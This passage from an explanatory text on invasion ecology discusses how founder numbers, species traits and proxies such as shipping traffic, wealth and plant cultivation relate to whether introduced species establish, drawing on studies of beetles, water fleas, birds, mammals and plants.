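| 10 | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 100 | 95% | 50% | 52% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The three curves are hard to tell apart for small groups but differ greatly for large ones. The curve in the last column keeps rising slowly because a beta distribution gives every site some chance of success, however small. The curve would level off permanently below 1 only if the species had no chance at some sites, or if bad luck could strike all the founders together.

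Duncan fitted his equation to data on dung beetles that Australia's national science agency released between 1969 and 1984 to break down cattle dung. *Onthophagus gazella* established in 223 of 293 introductions. The number released, which ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles, explained almost none of the variation in success, while temperature explained most of it. All 37 introductions failed where the wettest quarter averaged below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25°C. Founder number could make a measurable difference only in a narrow range between those temperatures.

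*Onitis alexis* established in 46 of 98 introductions, and larger releases succeeded more often. The fitted chance that a single beetle would establish a population was low at every site, averaging 0.0019. If every site had that average value, a release would need about 365 beetles for a 50% chance of establishing and about 1,600 for a 95% chance.

These two species show that founder number can appear decisive or irrelevant depending on the range of sites. They do not show which pattern is more common, because Duncan chose them for their contrast. The range of release sizes also matters. All of these introductions involved at least 50 beetles, and founder number might have mattered for *Onthophagus gazella* in smaller groups.

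Variation among sites also makes *c* hard to interpret. It flattens the average curve, while an Allee effect makes the curve more S-shaped, so the two effects can partly cancel out. A fitted *c* close to 1 therefore does not prove that founders succeed or fail independently. Duncan notes that his models could detect an Allee effect only if environmental variation were weak.

### Estimates for the spiny water flea

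Gertzen and colleagues estimated how establishment probability rises with founder number in *Bythotrephes longimanus*, the spiny water flea, a predator that invaded the North American Great Lakes in the 1970s and 1980s. It reproduces asexually in summer. In autumn it produces males, mates and lays resting eggs, which survive the winter after the adults die. A lone female can start a population in July, but her descendants must find mates before winter.

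The researchers hung 19 plastic enclosures, each holding about seven cubic metres of water, in an Ontario lake where the species already lived. They stocked them with between one and 32 animals in August 2008, collected the resting eggs in October and hatched them in the laboratory after an artificial winter. Eggs from eight enclosures hatched. The researchers combined these results with field data in a population model and ran 1,000 simulations for each founder number and introduction date. They then fitted this curve to the results:

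*P* = *κ*[1 − exp(−*αN*ᶜ)]

Here *κ* is the upper limit on the probability of establishment. For introductions up to mid-August, *c* was about 1, *α* about 0.2 and *κ* about 0.78. Over the next five weeks, *c* rose towards 1.5 and *α* fell to about 0.05, while *κ* hardly changed. Their equations for these changes give the following probabilities.

| Founders | Introduced by mid-August | Introduced in mid-September |
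|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 48% | 29% |
| 10 | 66% | 55% |
| 20 | 76% | 73% |
| 32 | 78% | 75% |

Animals that arrive early have time to multiply before they need mates, so the Allee effect hardly matters for them, whereas late arrivals have to mate while they are still few.

The ceiling of 75–78% is surprising because the enclosures had nearly identical conditions. Egg production may have been correlated within each population, so that its members did well or badly together. Gertzen and colleagues suspect this was because the animals in each enclosure descended asexually from a few founders and so shared many traits. They caution that the pattern rests on few data points and that they proposed the explanation only after seeing the pattern.

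These estimates may be too high for real lakes. The enclosures kept out predators, and founders in a lake can drift much further apart, although wind and waves sometimes gather them. Gertzen and colleagues also counted a population as established if any of its eggs hatched, which does not guarantee that it would last. Even so, their estimates are far lower than those of an earlier model based on established populations. They gave two animals about a 25% chance of establishing, compared with 90% in the earlier model.

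### Smaller releases or fewer releases

An agency can lower propagule pressure by reducing the number of animals in each release or the number of releases. If *k* releases of *n* animals succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one establishes is

1 − exp(−*kαn*ᶜ).

If *c* is 1, halving the number of releases has the same effect as halving their size. With an Allee effect, halving their size lowers the chance of establishment more. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and *α* is 0.005. Ten releases of ten animals then have a 79% chance of producing a population. Halving the number of releases lowers this to 55%, and halving their size lowers it to 43%. To bring the chance below 25%, the agency would have to allow only one release of ten animals or ten releases of three, although the second option lets in three times as many animals in total.

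If *c* is below 1 because sites vary, reducing the number of releases helps more, provided the releases go to different sites. Releases at one site share its conditions, so the formula does not apply to them. In *Preventing biological invasions by understanding the processes leading to establishment*, Stringham also calculates how the probability changes when releases are not independent in space or time.

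*Managing propagule pressure to prevent invasive species establishments* (Stringham and Lockwood, 2021) presents a method for finding how far managers must reduce the size of releases, their number or both to reach a chosen probability of establishment. Managers can then compare the costs of the options. To use the method, they need to know release size, release number and the shape of the curve. Stringham and Lockwood found that the estimated probability could vary by over 50% if one or more of these were unknown.

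### Whether any number is safe

Under the formula, any founder number above zero carries some risk of establishment. Even a group below an Allee threshold can establish by luck. For the spiny water flea, Gertzen and colleagues found no date in the growing season when lakes would be entirely safe from invasion. The formula overstates the risk from a lone unmated animal that needs a partner to reproduce, because it still gives that animal a small chance of establishing.

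A number of founders is therefore safe only in the sense that it keeps the risk of establishment below a chosen level. In the earlier example with *c* at 2, a group of five founders has a 1% chance of establishing, but if 100 such groups arrive independently, the chance that at least one establishes is 63%. Setting an acceptable risk for each release is of little use without also limiting the number of releases or the period they cover.

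The low end of the curve matters most for setting such a limit and is the hardest to estimate. The two spiny water flea curves differ by only three percentage points at 32 founders, but a single founder is nearly four times as likely to succeed in one as in the other. Someone with data only for large groups could easily extrapolate along the wrong curve.

A number of founders that is safe in one place may be risky in another. Saccaggi, Wilson and Terblance (2021), in *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*, introduced flies at different temperatures, either all at once or in several batches. Batching made little difference overall, but it lowered the flies' chances of establishing at the hot extreme and raised them at the cold one. A limit on batch size would therefore not protect equally against establishment at both extremes.

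### Curves fitted across many species

Few species have enough recorded introductions to fit a separate curve for each, so researchers often pool data across species. The pooled curve can describe the group well and still be wrong for every species in it. Suppose people release three species equally often, and each founder independently has a probability of establishing a population of 0.5 in species A, 0.01 in species B and 0.0001 in species C.

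| Founders | Species A | Species B | Species C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% | 70% |

The average probability of establishment rises by 15 to 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in founders, but no single species follows this pattern. Going from ten founders to 100 greatly increases species B's chance of establishing but makes almost no difference to species A's.

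Pooling data from different species and places may help explain why the worldwide bird records show a weaker effect than experiments do. If founders succeed independently and with equal chances, a tenfold increase in their number multiplies the odds of establishment by at least ten. The experiments found an effect close to this. The effect in the bird records was much smaller, even after researchers allowed for family, order and location, perhaps partly because those categories miss much of the variation.

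Pooling data from closely related species may be less misleading. In a 2009 analysis by Bertolino, cited by the National Academies, the initial number of animals alone explained 55% of the variation in establishment among squirrels of the genus *Sciurus*. *Per capita invasion probabilities* (2013) pools far more widely, proposing a single figure for the chance that any organism discharged in ballast water establishes as a new species. If 1,000 founders of each species in the table arrived, about 2.1 species would establish on average, or 0.0007 per animal. This per-animal average is seven times too high for species C and about 700 times too low for species A.

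A pooled curve is better for predicting how many species will establish in total. Brockerhoff, Kimberley and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting how altering propagule pressure changes establishment rates*, modelled this for 444 species of bark and longhorned beetle, using 13,828 records of beetles intercepted by border inspectors in the United States and New Zealand. They concluded that treatments of imported goods must be highly effective to reduce future invasions substantially, because the relationship is not a straight line. For the invented species, for example, cutting arrivals by 90%, from 1,000 founders of each species to 100, lowers the expected number that establish only from 2.1 to 1.6. Such a forecast assumes the mix of species stays the same. If trade brought more species like A, establishments could rise even while the total number of animals fell.

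## Whether and why introduction effort outpredicts species traits

People release some animal species in far larger numbers than others, which can make an irrelevant trait look like the cause of success. Suppose settlers release 100 birds of each species they know from home and ten of every other species. By coincidence, the species from home all have white wing bars and the others have none. Wing bars have no effect on survival, and every founder's line dies out with probability 0.97. A release of ten birds then has a 26% chance of establishing (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and a release of 100 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A biologist who did not know the release sizes would conclude that wing bars raise the chance of establishment from 26% to 95%.

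Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac argue in *Propagule pressure* that biologists should rule out introduction effort before they propose any other explanation. Their null model predicts establishment from how many individuals people introduce and how often, so a trait matters only if it explains something that introduction effort does not. For the birds with wing bars, the null model predicts the 95% establishment rate that the biologist observed, which leaves nothing for wing bars to explain. The model predicts a 26% rate for releases of ten birds, so if releases of ten birds with thick plumage established 40% of the time, the extra 14 percentage points would be evidence that thick plumage helps.

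Colautti and colleagues call uneven releases of this kind propagule biases. They suspect one in the flowering rush, *Butomus umbellatus*, around the North American Great Lakes. Plants with three sets of chromosomes have larger flowers and grow more widely there than plants with two sets, probably because people introduced them more often for their flowers. The large flowers themselves are less likely to have helped the species invade, because these plants produce very few viable seeds by comparison.

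The choice of comparison group can also create a false pattern, as Colautti and colleagues illustrate with a uniform establishment rate of 15%. Suppose half of the 1,000 plant species in a region have showy flowers, and gardeners elsewhere import 160 showy species and 40 plain ones. At that rate, 24 showy species and six plain ones establish, so showy species make up 80% of the established aliens but 50% of the flora they came from. Comparing the established species with the failed imports removes this bias, because 80% of the failures are also showy. The same comparison would not remove the bias in the wing-bar example, which comes from how many birds of each species people released.

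Real floras show the same effect. Australasian species make up a larger share of the cultivated plants that have naturalised in southern Africa than of the world's flora. *Characteristics of the naturalized flora of Southern Africa* attributes this entirely to people having been more likely to introduce these species.

Colautti and colleagues reviewed published studies and found that introduction effort usually had a positive effect, but only three of 13 species characteristics showed a consistent pattern across establishment and later stages. Successful invaders tended to germinate well, reproduce prolifically and occupy habitats similar to those of the species they were compared with. This tally probably makes traits look weaker than they are. Four of the 13 characteristics had too few results to test, including a history of invading elsewhere, which was associated with success in all six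 cases that examined it. The researchers also counted results without measuring effect sizes, and took them from abstracts, which often omit null findings.

### Predictors that compete with effort

A broader search for consistent predictors covered 49 studies and 115 characteristics in seven groups of organisms, from birds to shellfish. Three predictors were associated with establishment in at least four independent datasets, and no study contradicted them: a good match between the species and the new climate or habitat, a history of invading elsewhere, and the number of individuals that arrived or were released. No trait such as body size or fecundity predicted establishment as consistently. But introduction effort could partly explain why the first two predictors were associated with establishment, so it matters whether researchers controlled for it.

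Sol, Maspons and colleagues (2012) examined how birds' breeding strategies affect their success in *Unraveling the Life History of Successful Invaders*. Vall-llosera's thesis, *Avian invasions*, contains an earlier version of this work and gives detailed results. Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015) studied mammals in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*. For *Climate matching drives spread rate but not establishment success*, Abellán, Tella and colleagues used a century of records from Spain and Portugal, where most introduced birds are now escaped pets or other unplanned releases. *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history* covers frogs and toads.

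| Study | What it compared | Control for effort | What predicted establishment, apart from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vall-llosera | 2,760 bird introductions worldwide | Number released, known for 832 introductions | Many breeding attempts in a lifetime, a large brain for the body's size, use of several habitats |
| Capellini and colleagues | 149 introduced mammal species | Whether people had released the species at more than four locations | Large litters and possibly a long breeding life |
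| Abellán and colleagues | Introduced birds in Spain and Portugal, of which 26 species established | Propagule pressure and years since first introduction | Tolerance of varied climates; among cage birds, capture from the wild |
| *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history* | Frogs and toads | No direct control, because records rarely give founder numbers | Introduction pathway and climate match |

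In Vall-llosera's results, neither the number of eggs a species lays each year nor its maximum growth rate predicted establishment, with or without a control for the number released. This contradicts the common idea that fast breeders make the best invaders. Birds did better if they spread their reproduction over many attempts, by living long, raising several broods a year or both. If such a bird loses one brood in an unfamiliar place, it loses only a small part of its lifetime reproduction.

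The thesis measures this strategy by "brood value", which is

log₁₀(1 / number of breeding attempts in a lifetime).

In the best model, which also included the number released, relative brain size and habitat use, ten times as many breeding attempts multiplied the odds of establishment by about eight. Such an increase lowers brood value by 1, and the coefficient of brood value was −2.078 (e²·⁰⁷⁸ ≈ 8). The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 36 for this multiplier. In a larger set of introductions, analysed without those controls, the multiplier was about ten, so differences in introduction effort seem to explain little of the effect.

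Controlling for effort can also make a trait look more important. Each extra egg in a clutch lowered the odds of establishment by about 10% before Vall-llosera controlled for the number released, and by about 22% afterwards. Game birds may be part of the reason, since they lay large clutches and people release them in large numbers. However, the first estimate comes from 2,593 introductions and the second from 809, so the change may instead be due to differences between the samples. When the model also included relative brain size, the effect of clutch size fell to about 9% and was no longer significant. Traits can therefore be confounded with each other as well as with effort.

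For mammals, Capellini and colleagues found strong evidence that effort and litter size both matter, but their method favours effort. They counted a species as successful if it had established at least once anywhere, and they measured effort by the number of locations. A species with a 30% chance of establishing at each location has a 97% chance of establishing at least once if people release it at ten locations, even if every release is the same size. Their result is therefore weak evidence about founder number, although species released at more locations also tended to have more individuals released.

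The direction of their trait effects is more reliable than the size, which is hard to interpret. They report that each extra day of breeding life raises the relative probability of establishment by 1.8%, which is implausibly large. This may be because they converted traits to a logarithmic scale, on which one unit is a tenfold change.

Evidence on climate match is mixed, even among studies that controlled for effort. Redding and colleagues, whose catalogue covered more than 4,000 bird introductions according to The Conversation, ranked climate and other local conditions above founder number. Abellán and colleagues found no link between climate match and establishment in Spain and Portugal, perhaps because the fairly mild climate there suits most of the birds that escape. Ten of the 26 established species first settled in cities. All ten were popular cage birds, so more of them may have escaped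 there, though the warmth of cities might also have helped them.

In frogs and toads, climate match may partly stand in for effort if people move more animals between places with similar climates.

Effort can also explain why species that have invaded elsewhere are more likely to establish. Suppose people always release half of all species in groups of 100 and the other half in groups of 10, and each founder's line again dies out with probability 0.97. A species that established in one country then has an 80% chance of establishing in the next, compared with 30% for a species that failed. The species do not differ biologically, but past success indicates how many animals people usually release. Invasion history would still be useful for forecasting, as long as people kept releasing each species in the same numbers.

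### Why measured traits explain so little

Founder numbers vary over several orders of magnitude, while most traits vary much less, which favours founder number when predictors are compared by how much variance they explain. In the worldwide bird records, having ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 2.6 after researchers allowed for bird group and location, whereas having ten times as many breeding attempts multiplied them by about eight. But increasing a release from two birds to 1,000 multiplies the odds by about 13, which is similar to the roughly twelvefold effect of going from about ten breeding attempts to 160, roughly the range among the birds Vall-llosera plotted. These estimates come from different models, and the one for breeding attempts is imprecise, but they suggest that much of founder number's advantage as a predictor comes from how widely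 it varies.

A trait also has one value for a whole species, whereas the number released can differ between introductions. Vall-llosera's 2,760 introductions involved 428 species, or about six per species. If a species established in three places and failed in three others, its average clutch size cannot explain the difference.

Vall-llosera's best model gives a rough idea of how much unmeasured traits could explain. The variance that remains after accounting for its four predictors is 1.8 between species and 3.0 between countries. Chance variation in a logistic model has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.3, so differences between species make up about 22% of the variation that the predictors leave unexplained, and differences between countries about 37%. Some of the variation between species may come from errors in the recorded numbers, but unmeasured traits could also contribute.

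Species averages also leave out differences between individuals. Among the cage birds in Spain and Portugal, species that traders caught in the wild established more often than captive-bred ones, even after Abellán and colleagues controlled for how many birds were imported. Birds bred in captivity for generations may have lost some of their ability to find food and avoid predators, which trait data from wild birds would not show.

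The benefit of a trait can depend on how many animals people release. In the model of independent founders, faster population growth can greatly improve a single founder's chances but make almost no difference to the chances of a release of 50, so a study of large releases could miss its effect. In Vall-llosera's data, the estimated effect of growth rate increased as the analysis narrowed to smaller releases, but it was never statistically significant.

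The effect of a trait can also depend on the site. Thick plumage might help in cold places and harm in hot ones, leaving an average effect of zero. Moulton and Cropper (2014), in *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*, compared introductions to New Zealand, Australia and the United States, and separately examined 13 species released in all three. The pattern of success differed significantly between the countries. Traits alone cannot explain why the same species fared differently in different places. Differences in introduction effort could, however, so the result is only indirect evidence that the effects of traits vary by site.

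Transport and human choice narrow the range of traits before any animal is released. If every fragile species dies at sea, all the species that arrive will be hardy, and hardiness cannot explain which of them establish. Capellini and colleagues found that people were more likely to introduce mammals with large, frequent litters and long breeding lives. In their sample, people had introduced 172 of 518 species, and 121 of the 149 with a known outcome had established somewhere. Litter size still predicted success among the introduced species, so selection before release may have weakened its apparent effect but did not remove it.

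### When controlling for effort hides a trait's effect

The settlers did not choose their birds for their wing bars, so controlling for the number released correctly removed that trait's apparent effect. The same adjustment can mislead if a trait affects how many animals people release. Suppose merchants ship 100 birds of every species, and 80 of each hardy species but only 20 of each fragile one survive to be released. If each founder's line dies out with probability 0.97, the hardy species have a 91% chance of establishing and the fragile ones a 46% chance. A biologist who compares releases of equal size will find no effect of hardiness, although hardiness caused the whole difference in establishment.

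Statisticians call the number released a mediator in this case, because it is a step through which hardiness affects establishment. Whether to control for it depends on the question. To learn whether hardiness helps birds after release, biologists should compare releases of equal size. To predict which species will establish if merchants ship them, they should also include the advantage that hardy species gain during the voyage.

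Capellini and colleagues' results are consistent with large litters aiding establishment partly by increasing introduction effort. If people release prolific mammals in more places because they are easy to breed, controlling for the number of locations removes this part of the benefit. The remaining effect of litter size would then understate its full contribution.

The problem is probably common in plants, since gardeners prefer species that grow fast and withstand cold. Cold hardiness could help a plant naturalise both by keeping it alive in the wild and by encouraging people to plant it. In *Introduction bias affects relationships between the characteristics of ornamental alien plants*, Maurel, Hanspach and colleagues set out to separate these direct and indirect effects in plants introduced to Germany for horticulture. *Naturalization of introduced plants is driven by life‐form‐dependent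 cultivation biases* does the same for 13,718 introduced species in China's botanical gardens, of which 739 have naturalised. As its title indicates, it gives a leading role to cultivation biases, which differ between life forms.

Traits can still matter among plants that people have chosen to grow. In southern Africa, cultivated aliens naturalised more successfully if they had intermediate height and seed mass and a large leaf area relative to leaf weight. *Characteristics of the naturalized flora of Southern Africa* concludes that ignoring introduction biases can make a characteristic seem more or less important than it is.

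Controlling for effort can even make a species trait appear to affect establishment when it doesn't. Suppose an agency makes a large release if the public likes the species or if the site is good, and a small one otherwise. Among the large releases, every unpopular species is at a good site, while some of the popular ones are at poor sites. The unpopular species will therefore succeed more often, although popularity has no effect after release. To avoid this error, researchers have to measure site quality as well as the number released, or assign release sizes at random.

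These problems also affect governments that screen imports by species' traits. Colautti and colleagues warn that a country could ban harmless species because they resemble ones that people often introduce. It could also approve a species that has rarely established only because few people have imported it. Traders might then import enough individuals for the species to establish.

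## Trade, shipping, gardening and pet keeping as stand-ins for founder counts

People who introduce a species by accident usually don't know it. A beetle larva travels inside a packing crate, and someone notices the species years later, when it is common. By then nobody can work out how many beetles founded the population. Pyšek, Jarošík and colleagues note in *Disentangling the role of environmental and human pressures on biological invasions* (2010) that biologists have good records of how often people tried to introduce vertebrates, but not of how many plants or invertebrates arrived. About 90% of Europe's alien land invertebrates came in by accident.

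Deliberate trade leaves better records, but these are incomplete too. According to *Pressure of Invasive Alien Species Trachemys scripta on Native Species* (2026), domestic and unregulated sales of reptiles are much harder to track than legal imports. Some records also give the value of imports instead of the number of animals. The European Union imported live reptiles worth 4.3 million dollars in 2010, which could mean many hatchling turtles or far fewer rare snakes.

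Researchers therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for an unknown founder count. Common ones include ship traffic, import value, human population density and how widely people grow a plant.

### From traffic to founders

A proxy such as ship traffic measures only the first step of an introduction. Only some ships carry the species, some of the animals aboard die on the way, and only some of the survivors get into the harbour.

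| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Ships arriving each year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of ships carrying the crab | 20% | 50% |
| Crabs aboard each of those ships | 50 | 100 |
| Share surviving the voyage | 10% | 50% |
| Share of survivors released into the harbour | 30% | 60% |
| Founders each year | 300 | 3,000 |

Route A has five times the traffic but a tenth of the founders. Traffic ranks routes correctly only if the later steps are similar on every route or differ much less than traffic does. Neither condition is guaranteed. *Quantifying the probability of a successful marine bioinvasion* lists voyage length among its main risk factors, and Sardain, Sardain and Leung (2019), in *Global forecasts of shipping traffic and biological invasions to 2050*, note that bulk carriers generally release more ballast water than vehicle carriers.

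For pets, the uncertain step is how many escape or are released. If owners release one in 20 snakes but only one in 1,000 finches escapes, 500 pet snakes lead to 25 founders and 10,000 pet finches lead to ten.

### Gravity models of boats and ships

When nobody has recorded the traffic itself, researchers can estimate it with a gravity model. The name comes from Newton's law, in which the attraction between two bodies increases with their masses and decreases with the distance between them. In a gravity model of pleasure boats, a large lake attracts more boaters than a small one, and a near lake more than a distant one. A simple version is

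share of a town's boats that go to a lake = (*W*/*D*ᵍ) ÷ (the sum of *W*/*D*ᵍ over all lakes)

where *W* is the lake's attractiveness, often its area, *D* is its distance from the town, and *g* sets how strongly distance deters people.

Suppose a town has 1,000 boats and two lakes within reach. The small lake covers 10 square kilometres and is 20 km away, and the large one covers 40 square kilometres and is 40 km away. If *g* is 1, the large lake gets 667 of the boats. If *g* is 2, each lake gets 500, and if *g* is 3, the large lake gets 333. Modellers therefore have to estimate *g* from data, for example by asking boaters where they went.

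To predict invasions, the model also has to include boat movements from infested lakes to clean ones. Suppose the small lake has zebra mussels, *g* is 2, and boaters choose a lake independently for each trip. A quarter of the boats, or 250, will visit the small lake on one trip and the large lake on the next. If 2% of those boats carry live mussels, five will bring mussels to the large lake.

Leung and colleagues used a gravity model of traffic to estimate the arrival of zebra mussels in Michigan's lakes. They tested the traffic model and the dose-response curve together against later invasions, so the test could not show how accurate either was by itself. If people inspected busy lakes more often, they would have found mussels there sooner, making the predictions look more accurate than they were.

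Sardain and colleagues used a gravity model to predict the world's merchant ship traffic. They had records of more than 50 million voyages by 81,305 ships between 2006 and 2014, and grouped coastal countries into 15 regions. Predicted traffic between two regions depends on the size of each economy, the population of each region, the distance between them, and social ties such as a common language or a trade agreement. The model also corrects for lasting gaps between predicted and actual traffic, so if two regions had twice the predicted traffic in the past, it doubles their later predictions.

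The traffic model was validated by fitting it to data from 2006–2009 and using it to predict traffic in 2014. It explained 90% of the variation in traffic between regions, and 59% to 93% for individual ship types. It predicted that total traffic would grow by a factor of 1.81, and the actual factor was 2.03. It also predicted traffic better than assuming no change, so its success did not come only from busy routes remaining busy.

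### From ship traffic to marine invasions

Sardain and colleagues then turned traffic into invasions with a model that Seebens, Gastner and Blasius published in 2013. It multiplies three probabilities for each voyage:

- the species is alien to the destination: (1 + *γ*/*d*)^(−*β*), where *d* is the distance between the ports
- the ship introduces it alive: (1 − e^(−*λB*)) × e^(−*μt*), where *B* is the volume of ballast water released and *t* is the length of the voyage in days
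- it establishes: *α* × exp{−½[(Δ*T*/*σ*_T)² + (Δ*S*/*σ*_S)²]}, where Δ*T* and Δ*S* are the differences in temperature and salinity between the ports.

The other symbols are constants. With the values that Sardain and colleagues used, a species from a port 10,000 km away has a 24% chance of being alien to the destination, and one from 2,000 km away has a 0.2% chance. About 63% of introductions survive a 20-day voyage. If the ports differ by 5°C and have equally salty water, the chance of establishment is about 0.009%. For ports 10,000 km apart, these figures give an invasion risk of about one in 76,000 per voyage. The chance of at least one invasion is 1.3% over 1,000 voyages and 3.9% over 3,000.

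The volume of ballast water hardly affects this result. Sardain and colleagues give *λ* as 45.74 per cubic metre, so a release of only 0.1 cubic metres already brings the first part of the introduction formula to 0.99. If that value is correct as printed, a ship that discharges 10,000 cubic metres is no riskier in the model than one that discharges ten. The model then counts voyages, which makes it closer to a measure of propagule number than of propagule pressure.

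Ships are forecast to make between 240% and 1,209% more voyages between regions in 2050 than in 2014, depending on how the world economy develops. The expected number of invasions per region would rise from 1.18 a year to between 3.9 and 23.4. If the environment changed but traffic did not, the number would fall slightly, to 1.14.

Some of the contrast between traffic and climate comes from how the model works. It treats each extra voyage as another independent chance of invasion, so while risks are low, tripling the voyages almost triples the invasions. It also adds up the risks from different source ports as though they were independent. But if later ships mostly bring species that earlier ships already brought, invasions will rise more slowly than traffic. Sardain and colleagues say their forecasts are better for comparing regions and scenarios than for estimating how many invasions will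 happen.

They also did not test the invasion part against recorded invasions. They adjusted its constants until its results resembled the probabilities that Seebens and colleagues had published, reaching a correlation of 0.85. This shows only that the two models agree. A later model from Seebens's group was tested against real records, and predicted whether particular ship-borne species were present in a given marine region with 77% accuracy. How good that is depends on how common the species are. If they were absent from 77% of regions, always predicting absence would be equally accurate.

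Seebens, who took no part in the forecast, says in Hakai Magazine's *As Global Shipping Grows, Prepare for a Surge of Invasive Species* that even a 200% increase in shipping could greatly increase marine invasions. His view deserves consideration, but the forecast uses his invasion model, so his view is not an independent check on it.

The forecast shows that traffic alone can be a poor guide to invasion risk. Sardain and colleagues expect the Mediterranean to receive six to nine times more traffic from northern Europe than from the region that includes Central America and the Caribbean, but eight to ten times fewer invasions. On these figures, each voyage from northern Europe is roughly 50 to 90 times less risky. They attribute this to environmental differences, but the distance formula could account for most of it, since nearby seas already share many species.

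### Wealth and population density in Europe

Some proxies are less directly linked to the arrival of organisms than ship traffic is. Pyšek and colleagues compared the number of established alien species in 55 European countries, regions and islands, for ten groups of organisms from mosses to mammals. They adjusted for area and tested 13 possible predictors, including climate, land cover, population density and wealth. They measured wealth as accumulated capital rather than a single year's income, because alien species have accumulated over centuries.

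Across all groups, the best regression tree (a method that repeatedly splits the regions by their values on one predictor at a time) explained 25.6% of the variation. Population density accounted for 18.0% and wealth for 7.6%. The regions with the most alien species had more than 91 people per square kilometre and wealth above about $250,000 per person. The researchers chose how many splits to keep by repeatedly fitting the tree to nine-tenths of the data and checking it on the rest. This cross-validation guards against finding patterns in noise, but it does not test whether the tree would predict invasions on another continent or in another decade.

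Pyšek and colleagues conclude that human influences overwhelm those of climate and geography, but their figures support this less strongly than the regression tree suggests. In a separate analysis, wealth and population density together were associated with 17.2% of the variation, and climate with 17.0%. Most of this was the same variation, because Europe's rich and crowded regions also tend to have similar climates. Only 3.8% was associated with the human factors alone, which was statistically significant, and 0.4% with climate alone, which was not. This is good evidence that human activity has an effect of its own, but the analysis cannot show which factor caused the larger, shared part.

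The results also differed between groups of organisms. Only human factors predicted the number of alien insects and fungi, which often arrive in contaminated goods. No factor predicted the number of alien fish, perhaps because people all over Europe have stocked waters with them for food and sport, in rich and poor regions alike.

When wealth and population density predict alien species, they may do so for reasons other than the number of arrivals. Pyšek and colleagues warn that these measures also reflect disturbed habitats and eutrophication, the enrichment of soil and water with nutrients. *Distribution of alien animal species richness in the Czech Republic* uses human population as an indirect measure of propagule pressure and finds that it is strongly associated with the number of alien animal species, especially invertebrates. The study suggests that many of these invertebrates arrived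 as pests of stored goods. A city receives more goods than a village, but it also has more warehouses where these pests can live, so population could predict the number of pest species even if equal numbers arrived everywhere.

Rich countries may also find a larger share of their alien species. Suppose two countries each have 400 established alien species, but one has found 90% of them and the other 50%. Their lists will contain 360 and 200 species, so the first country will look much more invaded.

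Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing factors underlying the reporting of established non-native species*, looked for this effect in European countries. Economic predictors alone explained 12.2% of the variation in the number of established species that countries reported, and research effort alone explained 9.1%. Countries with denser populations or more tourists also reported more alien species. Survey effort therefore seems to matter almost as much as the economy. Pyšek and colleagues did not include survey effort among their predictors, so their earlier results for wealth are harder to interpret.

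But the measure of research effort is itself a proxy. Haubrock and colleagues counted long-term studies of macroinvertebrates (invertebrates large enough to see without a microscope), while more than half of the alien species in their data were plants. A country with many such studies may also have many botanists, or it may just be wealthier. Badly invaded countries may also pay for more monitoring, in which case the invasions cause the research effort.

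Another problem is that all these studies count species. A country that imports more species may have more established aliens even if no species arrives in larger numbers, so their results could reflect colonization pressure instead of propagule pressure.

For traded land vertebrates, researchers can measure colonization pressure directly. *Quantifying global colonization pressures of alien vertebrates from wildlife trade* (2023) identifies 7,780 species in the live trade worldwide, of which about 86% are traded as aliens. About 12% of these aliens have established populations. Countries with higher incomes, larger populations and more trading power import more alien species. The number of species imported and island status consistently predicted how many species established, while social and economic factors mattered only for some groups of animals. Wealth may therefore predict how many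 alien vertebrates establish largely because rich countries import more species.

### Plants that people grow

Proxies that describe a species, such as how widely people use it, bear more directly on the claim about founders because they can help explain why one species establishes and another does not. *Economic use of plants is key to their naturalization success* (van Kleunen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combined a list of the world's economic plants with a database of plants that have naturalized somewhere outside their native range. Of 11,685 economic plants, 41.0% had naturalized, compared with 2.3% of all other seed plants, an 18-fold difference.

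That comparison mixes two stages of invasion. Most of the other roughly 314,000 plants have probably never left their native range, so they could not have naturalized elsewhere. The 18-fold difference therefore includes the effect of being moved at all, as well as any effect of being planted in large numbers.

The same paper reports that about 60,000 other plant species, outside the economic list, grow at least occasionally in domestic gardens. About 7,200 plants without a listed economic use have naturalized. Even if all of these were garden plants, only about 12% of the 60,000 would have naturalized. So among plants that people have grown, those on the economic list seem to have naturalized at least three times as often as the others. This fits the idea that widespread planting helps plants naturalize, although economic plants also differ from other garden plants in their traits and in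 how long ago people introduced them.

Differences between uses point the same way. The next table gives the share of plants with each use that have naturalized.

| Use | Plants | Naturalized |
|---|---|---|
| Honey production | 202 | 74% |
| Animal feed | 836 | 69% |
| Environmental uses, mostly ornamental | 5,666 | 55% |
| Medicines | 3,104 | 52% |
| Materials such as timber, fibre and wax | 2,190 | 41% |
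| Sources of genes for crop breeding | 2,758 | 27% |

Many plants have several uses, which complicates the ranking. More than 90% of honey plants have another use, so their success may be due mostly to those other uses. Among plants with only one use, those grown for animal feed or environmental purposes were the most likely to naturalize. Farmers sow fodder over large areas year after year, whereas breeders need only a few plants as a source of genes. Plants with more uses were also more likely to naturalize, and did so in more regions.

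Van Kleunen and colleagues did not know how many individuals of each species people had planted, so they inferred propagule pressure from these patterns. But fodder plants also tend to grow fast and yield a lot, which could help them in the wild even if people had sown only a few. Plants with many uses may also have had more time to naturalize. Van Kleunen and colleagues cite an earlier study of Central European plants in North America, which found that people had introduced the more useful species sooner and that this explained their greater success.

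How long nurseries have sold a plant is another possible proxy, but it could mislead because hardy plants are both sold for longer and more likely to naturalize. Suppose a nursery in a warm region tries 100 species of shrub. Fifty cannot survive the summers, so the nursery drops them after two years. It sells the other 50 for 20 years, and 20 of these naturalize. Length of sale would predict naturalization very well, even if every wild population came from shrubs sold in the first two years.

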